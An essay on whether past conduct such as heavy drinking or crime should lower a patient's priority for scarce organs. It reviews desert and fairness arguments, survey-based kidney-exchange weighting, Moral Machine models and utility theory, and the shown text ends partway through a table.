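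Christiano (1999) replies that luck egalitarians can reject Anderson's description of their view and say that equality is only one of the things that matter. Course notes from Pomona College's *Philosophy, Politics, & Economics 160* similarly suggest that humanity can be a reason to treat someone even when equality doesn't require it. They add that Anderson may need such reasons herself, because some patients, such as the terminally ill, could not live as social equals even with good care. Arneson's *Luck egalitarianism and prioritarianism* (2000) defends a version that weighs both how badly off people are and how responsible they are. On such a view, a dying drinker has a strong claim to a liver, though slightly weaker than that of an equally sick patient who never drank.

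Anderson's objection also has less force when two patients need the same liver, because one of them will go without it under any rule. But Moss and Siegler proposed a rule for the whole waiting list. By their figures, up to about 28,000 people a year were dying of liver disease unrelated to alcohol. If just one in ten of them had been suitable for a transplant, they could have used every available liver. Most drinkers, placed lower on the list, would never have reached the top.

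So the penalty could easily be death, and several of the Norwegian clinicians thought any such sanction too harsh. One pointed out that hospitals treat handball injuries, as well as heart and lung disease caused by smoking. Another said it is hard to hold anything against a sick person "because there is a person lying there who needs help".

Some defenders of responsibility therefore want a smaller penalty. Doctors rank liver patients by a score from 6 to 40 that estimates how soon they will die without a transplant, and Veatch suggests subtracting a point or two for a history of alcoholism. Others would use responsibility only to break ties between patients who are otherwise equal. This would rarely affect anyone, but the penalty would not be small for a drinker who tied with a non-drinker, because he would lose the 50% chance of the liver that a coin toss would give him.

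Hu and Primc conclude that waiting time would be a better tiebreaker. It is easy to measure, and nobody has to judge how the patient lived. But it still depends partly on luck, since people whose disease progresses quickly have less time to wait.

They find responsibility most defensible as a tiebreaker when a patient has already received one liver and damaged it by drinking. He knew about the shortage and has already had a share of the supply. One of the Norwegian clinicians said that patients who go back to smoking after a lung transplant, or to drinking after a liver transplant, should not be offered another if they ruin the new organ. Another thought that people who had already had treatment had "used their opportunity", while many others were still waiting for theirs. This argument is about fairness and involves very little blame, so it would also count to some extent against a patient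 whose first transplant failed through bad luck.

### The argument from desert

The argument from desert can reach the man who committed the assault. It also has four premises:

- The patient is to blame for a serious wrong.
- People who are to blame for serious wrongs deserve to fare worse than people who are not.
- He has not yet received everything he deserves.
- Those who allocate medical care should take account of what patients deserve, and a lower place in the queue is a fitting response.

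It makes no difference whether the wrong caused the illness. Some writers apply the same idea to drinkers. *Liver Transplantation for Alcoholics with Terminal Liver Disease* reports that they call alcoholism "self-abuse" and say the liver damage it causes therefore merits less attention. Moss and Siegler don't go that far. They distinguish alcoholism from crimes and moral weaknesses, and deny that they are ranking the value of people's lives. They say hospitals tried such ranking when dialysis machines were scarce and were right to give it up.

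The man in the kidney case has served his sentence, which casts doubt on the premise that he deserves further punishment. If the court gave him the punishment he deserved, a lower place in the queue would punish him again for the same act. A defender of lower priority could answer that serving a sentence completes his legal punishment but doesn't make him as deserving as someone who never attacked anybody. Slides by the transplant surgeon Abecassis list a related reply about drinkers, that lower priority is "not a punishment" but a way to reaffirm their responsibility for their choices. The patient may find it hard to see the difference, since he loses the organ either way.

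If the wrongdoer never went to prison, counting his past conduct against him would not punish him twice. But if no court has convicted him either, the hospital would have to decide for itself that he was guilty.

The size of the penalty is also hard to defend. The kidney would give either patient ten more years of life, so replacing a coin toss with a rule against offenders takes five expected years of life from the man. That loss doesn't depend on how badly he hurt his victim. Somebody who committed an identical assault and stays healthy loses nothing, while a shoplifter with failing kidneys could lose as much as the violent offender if the rule covered all crimes. Courts try to make sentences fit offences, and a waiting list can't do that. The best reply is that the hospital has not chosen to impose a loss of this size, since one of the two patients will lose ten years whatever happens,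 and it seems better for that to be the one who has done serious wrong.

That answer leaves the question of whether hospitals should consider desert at all. Bunnik (2023), in *Ethics of allocation of donor organs*, holds that people have equal moral worth and that using their "own fault" to allocate organs is incompatible with it. But believers in desert can accept equal worth, just as a judge can send someone to prison without thinking that the prisoner's life matters less. Believers in desert do have to show that medical care is a proper place to give people what they deserve. If it is, good conduct should count too, and a hospital would owe a lifelong volunteer higher priority than a patient who had never helped anyone. Few respondents in the UK ventilator survey wanted that, which suggests that many people who would give criminals lower priority don't accept the general principle that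 care should depend on desert.

### Doctors as judges

Even someone who accepts the argument from fairness or the argument from desert might not trust doctors to apply it. Critics cited by Hu and Primc think doctors would become judges of their patients instead of advocates for them. Patients would have a reason to lie about drinking or drug use, and doctors would then make worse diagnoses. Doctors would also need a lot of time to investigate past conduct, and would then have to decide, without any formula, how much priority a patient should lose for a given degree of fault.

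The Norwegian clinicians shared several of these worries. One said that so many factors contribute to kidney failure that it is hard to blame a patient who ignored medical advice. Another thought that patients would find it hard to trust a doctor who denied them effective care. Several feared that penalties would fall mainly on already disadvantaged people. One clinician, whose patients had often been bullied or abused, said that penalties would mean "punishing them again and again".

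They gave little weight to what patients deserve, but they did not ignore it entirely. One transplant doctor called it "morally condemnable" for a patient to choose to drink again after receiving a liver. He also said that a patient's background is irrelevant once the team has found the patient suitable for a transplant: "We can't sit there like that and judge." The two remarks are consistent if he objects to wasting a donated organ rather than to past alcoholism. Others defended personal responsibility as a form of respect, because expecting patients to help themselves treats them as capable adults. That is a reason to ask something of patients, but not clearly a reason to give lower priority to those who fail.

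Defenders of penalties can answer that a public body could write the rules and doctors would only apply them. A criminal conviction is also much better evidence than a doctor's impression of how far someone's drinking was a free choice. This deals with part of the objection about authority, but drinking would still have to be assessed case by case, and there are signs that such assessments already go wrong. Mega and colleagues argue that ideas about who deserves a liver have the most influence when doctors decide whom to refer and whom to put on the waiting list. They cite evidence that psychosocial evaluation has more effect than the severity of liver failure on which patients with alcohol-related liver disease are listed, and that women with the disease are listed less often than men.

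### Whether a majority can settle it

The public has sometimes given a low priority to treating drinkers. *Liver Transplantation for Alcoholic Liver Disease* reports that when Oregon asked residents to rank 714 disorders and treatments, liver transplants came 364th for patients whose disease was unrelated to alcohol and 695th for those with alcoholic liver disease. Moss and Siegler cite a national poll in which doctors, nurses, employers and politicians shared the public's low opinion of treating alcoholic liver disease.

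Bunnik objects that what people prefer doesn't tell us what is right. She accepts that studies consistently find support for counting a patient's own fault, but thinks policymakers should not follow it, because addiction is an illness largely outside the patient's control. But she also lists people who decline vaccines among those the public would penalise. Addiction doesn't excuse them, so her case for these patients rests on equal moral worth alone.

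Moss and Siegler agree that a majority can be wrong, but they still think policymakers must take public values seriously. They cite a national task force which held that donated organs are a public resource and that the public must take part in deciding how to use them. This is an argument about who should decide, so it doesn't depend on the majority being right. Someone has to choose a rule, ethicists disagree about which, and the public provides the organs and much of the money. People who think a tax is unjust can still accept that parliament had the authority to pass it, and they could accept a rule about livers in the same way.

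But democratic authority has limits. Most people would deny that a majority may vote to put an ethnic minority last on the waiting list. A majority may give drinkers or offenders lower priority if equal consideration is one reasonable policy among several, but not if it is every patient's right. The designers of an allocation algorithm take a position on this when they decide which patient features to remove before training it on people's choices.

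A majority's view also has less authority when it depends on a factual mistake. In the German discussion groups, some people counted drinking against patients because they expected the transplants to fail. Mega and colleagues report that these patients survive a transplant about as well as other liver patients do. They also report that the United States and Europe have largely stopped requiring six months of abstinence, although individual centres still differ. In a 2011 study, carefully selected patients with severe alcohol-related hepatitis received livers without the usual wait, and 77% were alive after six months, compared with 23% of similar patients who had no transplant. A later French and Belgian study found that 34% of patients drank again after an early transplant and 25% after a standard one. People who knew these figures might still want to penalise drinkers, but they would need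 a reason other than the expectation that the transplant would fail.

Public opinion could also matter by affecting how many people donate. Moss and Siegler warn that support for transplants might fall if alcoholics received more than half of the livers. One of the Norwegian clinicians imagined parents who lose an 18-year-old son in a motorcycle accident and learn that his liver went to an elderly alcoholic. The risk of losing donations is a forward-looking reason, so a utilitarian who blames nobody would have to consider it. Suppose (the figures are invented) that equal treatment for drinkers would reduce donations from 1,000 livers a year to 980, and that all patients benefit equally from a transplant. Twenty fewer people would get a liver, and a utilitarian would put the drinkers lower on the list to prevent that.

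The same calculation would favour giving in to donors who refused to help an ethnic minority, so anyone who would refuse those donors' demand can't treat the number of livers as decisive. The calculation also requires evidence that donors would stop giving. The poll that Moss and Siegler cite shows which treatments people consider important, but someone can give alcoholics a low priority and still be willing to donate.

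## How AI models turn these choices into weights

To follow the public's views about past conduct, a kidney exchange would have to turn thousands of separate judgements into numbers that its matching algorithm can use. Freedman and colleagues carried out this process, from an opening survey to simulated transplants, with data from 2016 and 2017. They present the result as a demonstration and advise against using their weights on real patients.

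### Choosing the attributes

In the first survey, 100 people read a short description of the waiting list for donated kidneys. The researchers recruited them through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each person named four things that an allocation policy "morally ought to take into account" and four that it ought not to.

Two researchers sorted the answers into categories. They discarded factors that the existing algorithm uses, such as medical compatibility, and any category that more people wanted to exclude than include. That left eight categories.

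| Category | Ought to count | Ought not to count |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 80 | 10 |
| Behavioural health | 53 | 5 |
| General health | 44 | 9 |
| Dependants | 18 | 5 |
| Criminal record | 9 | 4 |
| Expected future | 8 | 1 |
| Contribution to society | 7 | 3 |
| Attitude | 6 | 0 |

Behavioural health covers things people generally think a patient can control, such as diet and drug use. General health covers conditions unrelated to kidney disease that people see as involuntary.

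The researchers kept only the top three categories, because the number of mentions fell sharply after the third. They dropped criminal record because few participants had thought of it, not because participants considered it unfair. It had more supporters than opponents. In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Incorporate Human Values*, a Duke University thesis on the same data, Freedman (2017) reports that 69% of respondents wanted to include criminal record. That figure is 9 out of 13 mentions, and at least 87 of the 100 participants never brought it up.

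Freedman and colleagues recognise the problem, and say that perhaps 30 participants would have answered yes to a direct question about criminal records. Chan and colleagues' ventilator surveys later showed how much more often people count a crime when they see it on a list. If the kidney researchers had started with a list, they might well have kept violent crime.

### Eight patients and 8,092 choices

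The researchers gave each of the three attributes two values. A patient was 30 or 70 years old, before diagnosis had one alcoholic drink a month or five a day, and had either no other major health problems or skin cancer in remission. This makes eight different patients.

Heavy drinking is the only past conduct in these descriptions. Freedman made the younger patients 30 instead of 20 so that the drinkers among them would not also be breaking the law. The drinking had to come before the diagnosis because patients who drink afterwards lose their place on the waiting list. The descriptions don't say whether alcohol damaged the patient's kidneys or whether the patient has stopped drinking, so participants could treat the drinking either as a fault or as a sign that the new kidney would be at risk.

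A new group of 289 people each saw all 28 possible pairs of patients and chose who should get the kidney in each pair, with no option to toss a coin. This produced 8,092 choices.

### From choices to scores

The researchers used the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each patient a score and predicts choices with this formula:

chance of choosing A over B = A's score ÷ (A's score + B's score)

A computer searches for the eight scores that make people's choices as probable as possible. Only the ratios between scores matter, so the researchers set the highest score, which belongs to the 30-year-old light drinker with no other health problems, to 1. A 30-year-old light drinker with cancer in remission scores 0.236, and a 30-year-old heavy drinker with no other health problems scores 0.103.

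These scores imply that 1 ÷ (1 + 0.236) = 81% of people would choose the healthy light drinker over the light drinker with a history of cancer, and that 1 ÷ (1 + 0.103) = 91% would choose him over the healthy heavy drinker. They also imply that 0.236 ÷ (0.236 + 0.103) = 70% would choose the light drinker with a history of cancer over the healthy heavy drinker, so heavy drinking counted for more than a history of cancer.

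The thesis lists how many people chose each patient in every pair, so we can check these predictions. The last one is correct, since 201 of the 289 participants (70%) chose the light drinker with cancer. The other two are too low, since the actual figures were 89% and 96%. In all four pairs where the patients differed only in drinking, 93–97% of participants chose the light drinker, while the scores imply 86–91%.

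A likely explanation is that each patient has a single score, which is used in seven different comparisons. People rarely disagree when one patient has every advantage, but they are split when one is younger and the other drinks less. A single score can't fit both situations exactly.

For one pair, the scores predict the wrong majority. A 70-year-old light drinker with no other illness scores 0.070, about twice as much as a 30-year-old heavy drinker with cancer in remission (0.036). The model therefore predicts that 34% of people would choose the younger patient, but 151 of 289 (52%) did. The older patient has the higher score because he won more of his comparisons overall. The narrow majority for the younger patient could be due to chance, but his share was still 18 percentage points higher than predicted.

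The scores measure how much people agree, not how strongly they feel. Suppose everyone thinks that heavy drinking makes a patient's claim very slightly weaker. They would all choose the light drinker, and the model would give the heavy drinker a tiny score. Similarly, the top score is more than four times the next one, but Freedman and colleagues say this doesn't mean that saving the first patient is more than four times as important.

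### Why the penalties multiply

Freedman and colleagues also fitted a simpler model with one weight for each attribute instead of a separate score for each patient. This model is linear, which means that it adds up the weights of a patient's attributes. It adds them on the scale of logarithms, so the scores themselves multiply:

score = e^(age weight + drinking weight + cancer weight) = age factor × drinking factor × cancer factor

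The logarithm is a natural choice because the Bradley-Terry model uses the ratio of two patients' scores. If one patient's score is ten times another's, the odds of choosing the first are ten to one. Each attribute therefore multiplies the odds by a fixed factor, regardless of the patient's other attributes.

The factors are 0.132 for heavy drinking, 0.291 for cancer in remission and 0.089 for being 70. A 30-year-old who drinks heavily and has cancer in remission scores 0.132 × 0.291 = 0.038.

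The published table seems to have these scores in the wrong rows. It gives 0.132 to the patient with cancer, 0.291 to the heavy drinker and 0.038 to the 70-year-old with no other drawback. 0.038 is the product of the other two scores, so it must belong to the patient who has cancer and drinks heavily. All the scores fit if they are listed in order of the patients' identification numbers, which differs from the order of the rows. Anyone who used the table as printed would conclude that cancer counted for more than drinking, but participants' choices showed the opposite. The table below puts the scores in what appears to be the right order.

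| Patient | Share of comparisons won | Direct score | Score from attribute weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30, light drinker, healthy | 94.0% | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 30, light drinker, cancer | 76.8% | 0.236 | 0.291 |
| 30, heavy drinker, healthy | 63.2% | 0.103 | 0.132 |
| 70, light drinker, healthy | 56.1% | 0.070 | 0.089 |
| 30, heavy drinker, cancer | 43.5% | 0.036 | 0.038 |
| 70, light drinker, cancer | 36.3% | 0.024 | 0.026 |
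| 70, heavy drinker, healthy | 23.7% | 0.011 | 0.012 |
| 70, heavy drinker, cancer | 6.4% | 0.003 | 0.003 |

The direct scores don't have to follow the simpler model's multiplication rule, so they show how well that model fits. Multiplying the direct scores for cancer and for heavy drinking gives 0.236 × 0.103 = 0.024, but the patient with both has a direct score of 0.036, about one and a half times as high. The other combinations show much the same pattern, in which a second drawback lowers a patient's score by a somewhat smaller proportion than it would on its own.

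Participants may really have thought this way, or some may have answered carelessly. Fourteen of the 289 chose the 70-year-old heavy drinker with cancer over the healthy 30-year-old light drinker. If about 5% of all answers were careless, even the least popular patient would win a few comparisons, and his score would not fall as far as it should.

The simpler model is still a fair summary. In the direct scores, heavy drinking multiplies a patient's score by between 0.103 and 0.162, depending on age and health, and the simpler model's single factor of 0.132 is in the middle of that range. But the simpler model assumes that drinking lowers every patient's score by the same proportion, so it can't show that people judge a young drinker more harshly than an old one.

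### Using the scores to break ties

In a kidney exchange, an algorithm finds groups of patients who can swap donors. Suppose a patient with blood type A has a type B donor, and two patients with type B each have a type A donor. The type A patient can swap with either type B patient, so one of those two will miss out. The standard algorithm chooses between the two arbitrarily.

Freedman and colleagues' version first finds the largest number of patients who can receive a kidney, based only on medical compatibility. Among the solutions that treat that many patients, it then picks the one with the highest total score. If the two type B patients differ only in their drinking, the algorithm always gives the kidney to the light drinker, even though the model predicted that 9% of people would choose the heavy drinker.

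A patient's drinking can't reduce the number of transplants in any round of matching. If one solution treats three patients and another treats two, the algorithm chooses the first, whoever the patients are. The researchers added this rule because participants had only compared one patient with one other, so their answers didn't show how to weigh one patient against several. Without the rule, one healthy 30-year-old light drinker would outweigh nine healthy 30-year-old heavy drinkers, whose scores add up to 9 × 0.103 = 0.93. Few people would accept that. Freedman's thesis suggests asking people to compare groups of different sizes in future, so that patients' characteristics could affect those decisions too.

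The size of the scores could still matter when two solutions treat the same number of patients. Suppose one solution treats the highest-scoring and the lowest-scoring patient, and the other treats two 30-year-old light drinkers with cancer. The totals are 1.003 and 0.472, so the algorithm picks the first. The researchers also tried weights that kept the same ranking but fell in tiny equal steps from 1 to 0.993. With those weights, the totals are 1.993 and 1.998, so the algorithm picks the second.

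Such cases made little difference. The researchers simulated five years of daily matching, 20 times for each version of the algorithm. Patient-donor pairs joined and left every day, and each planned match had a 50% chance of falling through, since real matches often fail at the last minute. The results were much the same with either set of weights, so the ranking mattered rather than the exact weights.

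Both the standard and the adapted algorithm matched about 62% of pairs overall. The standard algorithm matched every kind of patient at about that rate, while the adapted one matched the top-ranked patients nearly twice as often as the bottom-ranked ones.

Almost all of this difference came from pairs with blood types that are hard to match. A patient with type O can only take a kidney from a type O donor, and a donor with type AB can only give to a type AB patient. Other pairs did about equally well under both algorithms. A heavy drinker with type O blood could therefore lose his transplant while a similar drinker in an easily matched pair would lose almost nothing, even though nobody in the survey chose to penalise drinkers with type O blood more.

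### Models of the Moral Machine

Each question in the kidney survey compared two patients. The Moral Machine, the online game about self-driving cars, has groups on both sides, so a model of it has to combine the people in each group. The usual method gives every character a weight, adds the weights on each side and predicts that visitors will tend to save the side with the higher total. This is a Bradley-Terry model in which a side's score is e raised to the power of its total.

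*A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018) describes the characters by abstract features such as "female", "old" and "doctor". The weight of a female doctor then includes the weights for being female and being a doctor. Crossing on a red light is another feature with its own weight.

Their model also gives each visitor a separate set of weights, so it can represent both someone who cares a lot about jaywalking and someone who doesn't care at all. It assumes that people in the same group, such as a country, have broadly similar weights, and it uses the group to fill in what a few decisions can't show. Kim and colleagues fitted the model to eight of each visitor's decisions and used it to predict the other five. It predicted them better than versions that left out the group or the individual differences. All the versions included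 the traffic light, so the comparison doesn't show whether including it improved the predictions.

Noothigattu and colleagues (2018) handled disagreement differently. Freedman and colleagues describe this approach as modeling many individuals' moral decisions, then combining the models' choices by vote to decide what a self-driving car should do. The approach assumes that causing death and a few other features are morally relevant.

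*Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019) comes closest to testing whether lawbreaking improves predictions. It uses about 12.5 million decisions in which an empty car had to hit one of two groups of pedestrians. The same researchers repeated the work with about 15.2 million decisions in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (2019). The table shows how often each model correctly predicted decisions it had not been fitted to. Guessing would be right half the time.

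| What the model uses | First paper | Second paper |
|---|---|---|
| Number of characters, counting pets the same as people | 57.1% | not tested |
| One weight for all people and one for all pets | 63.0% | not tested |
| Only penalties for crossing illegally and for making the car swerve | not tested | 63.0% |
| A separate weight for each of the 20 characters | 73.2% | 71.9% |
| Separate character weights and both penalties | 76.3% | 75.6% |
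| The same, plus six types of contrast such as old against young | 77.1% | 76.0% |
| A neural network, which is free to combine the inputs in any way | 77.4% | 76.8% |

Adding the two penalties to the character weights improved accuracy by 3.1 points in the first paper and 3.7 in the second. Lawbreaking probably explains much of this gain, but we can't tell exactly how much, because the researchers always added both penalties together. In a comparison model, the weights were 0.95 for the traffic light and 0.27 for swerving. That suggests the light mattered more, although the weights depend partly on how the researchers coded the two variables.

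No model could have achieved a much larger gain, because visitors disagreed with each other about the same dilemmas. Even a model that always predicted the majority's answer to each dilemma would have been right only about 80% of the time.

None of these comparisons adds lawbreaking to a simple sum of lives. Agrawal and colleagues call the model with 20 character weights "Utilitarian", but the utilitarian rule counts each person's well-being equally. A higher weight for a child could reflect the extra years a child has to live, but that reasoning makes it hard to justify a higher weight for an executive than for a homeless person. The model closest to a sum of lives gives all people a single weight, and it was right 63% of the time. It could not do well because many dilemmas put the same number of people on each side, where it could do no better than chance.

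The "Utilitarian" model also includes a penalty for past misconduct, because the criminal is one of its 20 characters and has his own weight. The researchers therefore added a second kind of misconduct to the model when they introduced the penalty for crossing illegally.

### Criminals, dogs and children

A model that gives each character and each offence a fixed weight still makes errors. To find them, Agrawal and colleagues compared their simple model with the neural network instead of with the raw data, because the raw data contained some odd results. In one dilemma, 99% of 649 visitors chose to kill four people to save a dog and three cats. In 44 similar dilemmas, 11–26% chose to kill the people. The researchers treated the odd result as noise, and the network's prediction was close to the range for the similar dilemmas.

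The comparison showed that visitors usually saved people over animals, even when the people were crossing illegally and the car had to swerve. Adding a rule in favour of people made the model more accurate overall, but it made mistakes about criminals, so the researchers had to add another term that removed much of the criminal's advantage over animals.

Agrawal and colleagues checked this with a new experiment on Mechanical Turk, where participants chose between saving a dog and saving one of four men. Depending on the traffic light and the car's position, 63–78% saved the criminal, compared with 79–91% for a homeless man, an old man or an ordinary man. Only 37–56% of the original visitors to the Moral Machine had saved the criminal. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that people partly exclude criminals from the protection they give to other humans. They think the criminal's ordinary weight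 already covers retribution and fear of future harm. That depends on the model being right about how those motives work, and some participants might also have saved the dog because they wanted to punish the criminal.

Because so many terms overlap, no single weight shows how much people value a character. In the researchers' final model, the man and the dog have nearly equal weights, 0.339 and 0.333. Visitors valued the man more, and a separate rule in favour of people, with a weight of 1.034, accounts for most of the difference. For the same reason, the criminal's weight of -0.093 does not show by itself how much visitors valued him.

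Children who cross on red are another exception. When a boy was crossing illegally in front of the car and an old man was crossing legally, 64% of Moral Machine visitors saved the boy. When an adult was added to each side, only 52% saved the boy's side. A model that adds up fixed weights would predict no change, because the two adults cancel out. That prediction held when the boy was crossing legally, as 88% saved his side with or without the adults.

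Agrawal and colleagues suggest that people excuse children who may not know that they are doing wrong, but don't excuse an adult who is with them. They say a follow-up experiment supports this, but its printed results show the opposite, with the children's side doing better when an adult was present. They may have swapped the table's columns. The original data are clear, though, and suggest that the penalty for breaking the law depends on who broke it.

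### What designers decide before any learning

Freedman and colleagues describe their method as a mixture of a top-down approach, which gives a computer a moral theory to apply, and a bottom-up approach, which lets it learn from examples. The list of relevant attributes is a minimal theory, and the computer learns the weights from people's choices.

Leaving an attribute off the list gives it a weight of zero. In the case of one kidney and two patients, this algorithm would treat the man who committed an assault the same as the man who didn't, and its choice between them would be arbitrary. A utilitarian or a believer in equal rights might defend that, but the designers never had to, because criminal record was left out for being mentioned too rarely.

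Designers sometimes leave an attribute out on purpose. If the profiles had included race, the algorithm might have learned to discriminate, and Freedman argues in her thesis that this would be wrong even if it matched people's decisions. Removing race does not remove all bias, as Freedman and colleagues acknowledge. A weight on another attribute can still disadvantage a racial group if that attribute is more common in the group.

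The values an attribute can take also limit what a model can learn. The kidney model has scores for one drink a month and five a day, but none for a patient who drank heavily for years and has now been sober for a year. Many people would want to treat him differently from a man who drank until the week of his diagnosis, but no amount of extra data about the same eight patients would show how differently. The Moral Machine's "criminal" category is even less specific, so the model has to use the same weight for a shoplifter and a murderer.

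Designers also decide whether a penalty applies once to a whole group or to each person in it. Agrawal and colleagues subtract one fixed penalty from a side whose pedestrians are crossing illegally, however many there are. Kim and colleagues apply the penalty to each jaywalker. As an invented example, suppose every pedestrian adds 1 to a side and the penalty is 1.2. One person crossing legally is worth 1. With a single penalty, two jaywalkers are worth 2 - 1.2 = 0.8 and four are worth 4 - 1.2 = 2.8, so the model would sacrifice two jaywalkers to save the law-abiding pedestrian but would save four jaywalkers instead of that pedestrian. With a penalty for each person, four jaywalkers are worth 4 × (1 - 1.2) = -0.8, and the model would sacrifice any number of jaywalkers to save one person crossing legally.

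## Whether a utility function can represent desert

The kidney model gives heavy drinkers lower scores than light drinkers, and some Moral Machine models subtract points for crossing on red. Both are utility models, which give each option a number and predict that people tend to choose the higher one. People who hold past conduct against a patient can therefore break the utilitarian rule and still fit a utility model. It is easy to confuse three claims:

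- People are not utilitarians, because they don't count everyone's well-being equally.
- People don't maximise any utility function, because no set of numbers could reproduce their choices.
- A particular model fails because it leaves out a feature that people use.

Suppose someone saves the innocent patient instead of the man who committed the assault, even after learning that he can no longer hurt anyone. A simple utility function fits her choice, with 1 point for saving the innocent patient and 0.9 for saving the offender, even though she isn't following the utilitarian rule. A model given only how long each patient would live couldn't predict her choice, but adding the assault as a feature would fix this.

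### Choices that no utility function fits

To show that someone does not maximise any utility function, researchers would have to find choices that contradict each other. Considering patients' past conduct could lead someone to make such choices, as a hypothetical example with three liver patients shows.

| Patient | Past drinking | Years gained from a transplant |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | never heavy | 6 |
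| Ben | heavy for a few years | 8 |
| Carl | heavy for decades | 10 |

Suppose a doctor prefers the patient who would gain more years of life, unless one patient is much more at fault than the other, in which case she prefers the one less at fault. She chooses Ben over Ann and Carl over Ben, because in each pair the chosen patient would gain more years and is only slightly more at fault. But she chooses Ann over Carl, because Carl is much more at fault than Ann. A utility function that represented these preferences would have to assign Carl a higher value than Ben, Ben a higher value than Ann, and Ann a higher value than Carl, which is impossible.

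In the kidney interviews, Keswani and colleagues found that 10 of the 20 participants used thresholds or otherwise treated a feature non-linearly. Many such thresholds are a problem only for linear models. If a participant ignores drinking below a certain amount and penalises it above that amount, a utility function can include the jump. The doctor's threshold is different because it applies to the gap between two patients. Four participants also changed their opinions during the interview, and no fixed function fits their opinions both before and after the change.

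Researchers looking for contradictions need the same person to judge all three pairs, because a majority can prefer Ben to Ann, Carl to Ben and Ann to Carl even when each person's preferences are consistent. The kidney survey meets this requirement because each participant judged every pair of patients.

There is some evidence that people can depart from utilitarianism consistently. In *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*, Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues (2022) asked people how a country should end a war. In one version, six million soldiers will die if the country bombs no civilians, and about six fewer soldiers will die for every four civilians it kills. Killing four million civilians would lead to the fewest deaths, while someone who thinks it is always wrong to kill civilians would kill none. Many participants chose a number in between.

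Each participant judged 21 scenarios, which varied the number of soldiers at risk and how many of them each civilian death would save. The researchers tested the answers against the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preferences, a standard from economics. Roughly, a person fails if some of their choices imply that one solution is better than another and others imply the reverse, even through a long chain of comparisons. The participants' judgements passed, which means that some utility function could have produced them.

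The psychologist Joshua Greene, who attributes moral judgement to a contest between emotion and reasoning, replied that his theory also allows for compromises. *Reply to Greene* (Cosmides, Barbato and colleagues, 2023) answered that the theory can't explain compromises as consistent as these.

The civilians in the story had opposed the war. Guzmán and colleagues expect that the civilians' lives would probably count for less if they had supported it, which would make past conduct another influence on the weights. This is a prediction of their theory, but people could be consistent about numbers of deaths and less consistent about degrees of fault.

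### Writing desert into the outcome

Consequentializing is a general way to put desert into a ranking of outcomes. Douglas Portmore's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Consequentializing*, describes the method as keeping the consequentialist idea that an act is right if no alternative has a higher-ranked outcome, and then looking for a ranking that gives the same verdicts as a given non-consequentialist theory.

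The method depends on a broad definition of "outcome". Utilitarians usually use the word for what an act causes, but philosophers who consequentialize use it for everything that would be true if someone performed the act, including facts about the past. "A man who once committed an assault gets the kidney, and a man who never did goes without" is an outcome in this sense, and someone who believes in desert can rank it below the alternative.

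A mechanical version, the Footian Procedure, ranks the outcome of every act a theory permits above the outcomes of the acts it forbids in the same situation. The ranking copies the theory's verdicts, but only people who already accept those verdicts would find it convincing.

Some philosophers use consequentializing because they find consequentialism attractive but can't accept what utilitarianism implies. Others want to show that consequentialist and non-consequentialist theories differ only in notation. Seth Lazar's purpose is practical: he wants to apply the mathematics of decision-making under uncertainty to a non-consequentialist theory. Designers of utility models are in much the same position, since they need numbers that an algorithm can compare and don't have to believe that people reason about outcomes.

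Critics often call the method a gimmick. Portmore replies that this is no objection to people with Lazar's motive, who don't claim that the ranking is a plausible moral theory. Another complaint is that the ranking reverses the explanation by treating acts as wrong because their outcomes are bad. The philosopher W. D. Ross argued that if a broken promise is a bad thing, it is bad because breaking it was wrong. Similarly, a believer in desert may think it worse for the offender to get the kidney only because he has the weaker claim to it. She would then be using the number to record a judgement she had reached in another way.

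A method that could fit any choices would also give us no information about them. Even the doctor's choices between Ann, Ben and Carl fit a utility function if "Ann gets the liver instead of Ben" and "Ann gets the liver instead of Carl" are different outcomes with different numbers. But then every pair of patients has its own numbers, so we can't use the doctor's past choices to predict her choice between a new pair. The claim that people maximise a utility function is testable only once researchers have fixed which features may affect the numbers.

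### What resists consequentializing

Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, shows that the method has limits if the value of an outcome doesn't depend on who is choosing or what the alternatives are. He defines consequentialism as the view that the right acts are always the ones with the best outcome, according to exactly one ranking that covers every possible world. He proves that a moral theory fits this definition only if it meets three conditions:

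- **Agent neutrality.** The same options are right for everyone who faces the same choice. A theory fails if it says that a victim may put her attacker last but a hospital may not.
- **No moral dilemmas.** At least one option is always permissible. A theory fails if it says that withholding a ventilator from a dying patient is always wrong, because with two patients and one ventilator every choice would be wrong.
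- **Dominance.** If one option is right and another is wrong when both are available, the wrong one can't become right in a different situation where the right one is still available.

Brown illustrates a failure of dominance with a theory on which any option is acceptable if it produces at least 80% of the well-being of the best one. If three patients would gain 12, 10 and 8 years, the threshold is 9.6 years, so a doctor may treat the second patient but not the third. If the first patient leaves and another arrives who would gain 6 years, the threshold falls to 8 years, and the doctor may treat the third patient.

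A simple rule about desert meets all three conditions. If a hospital always treats the patient who is less at fault and tosses a coin when two are equally at fault, the rule is the same for every doctor, always permits something and ranks two patients the same way whether or not a third is waiting. The doctor with Ann, Ben and Carl can't meet all three conditions, because whichever of them she treats, she would have chosen one of the others over that patient if only those two had been waiting.

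Many philosophers respond by letting the ranking differ from person to person. The victim could then rank her attacker's recovery lower than the hospital does. Brown objects that there would then be no single good that everyone ought to maximise. He thinks the limits are good for consequentialism, because a theory compatible with every moral view would be empty.

### Adjusting well-being for desert

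Feldman (1995), in *Adjusting utility for justice*, proposes a ranking that takes desert into account. The value of a pleasure or pain depends on how much of it a person receives and how much they deserve. What they deserve depends not only on past misconduct but also on their past efforts, their legitimate claims and whether they have already had more or less than their share of pleasure.

Arrhenius points out in *Desert as Fit* that Feldman switches between two ideas. The merit idea is that a pleasure is worth more when its recipient deserves more. The fit idea is that value depends on how closely people get what they deserve. The two conflict when someone deserves 100 units of pleasure and receives one. On the merit idea, that unit should be especially valuable, but Feldman values the person's life at -49.

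Arrhenius develops the fit idea by adding two numbers, one for a person's well-being and one for how well it matches what the person deserves. To apply this to the kidney case with invented figures, suppose the innocent patient deserves ten more years, the offender deserves four, and each year above or below what a patient deserves subtracts one point.

| | Innocent patient gets the kidney | Offender gets the kidney |
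|---|---|---|
| Years gained | 10 | 10 |
| Innocent patient's mismatch | 0 | -10 |
| Offender's mismatch | -4 | -6 |
| Total | 6 | -6 |

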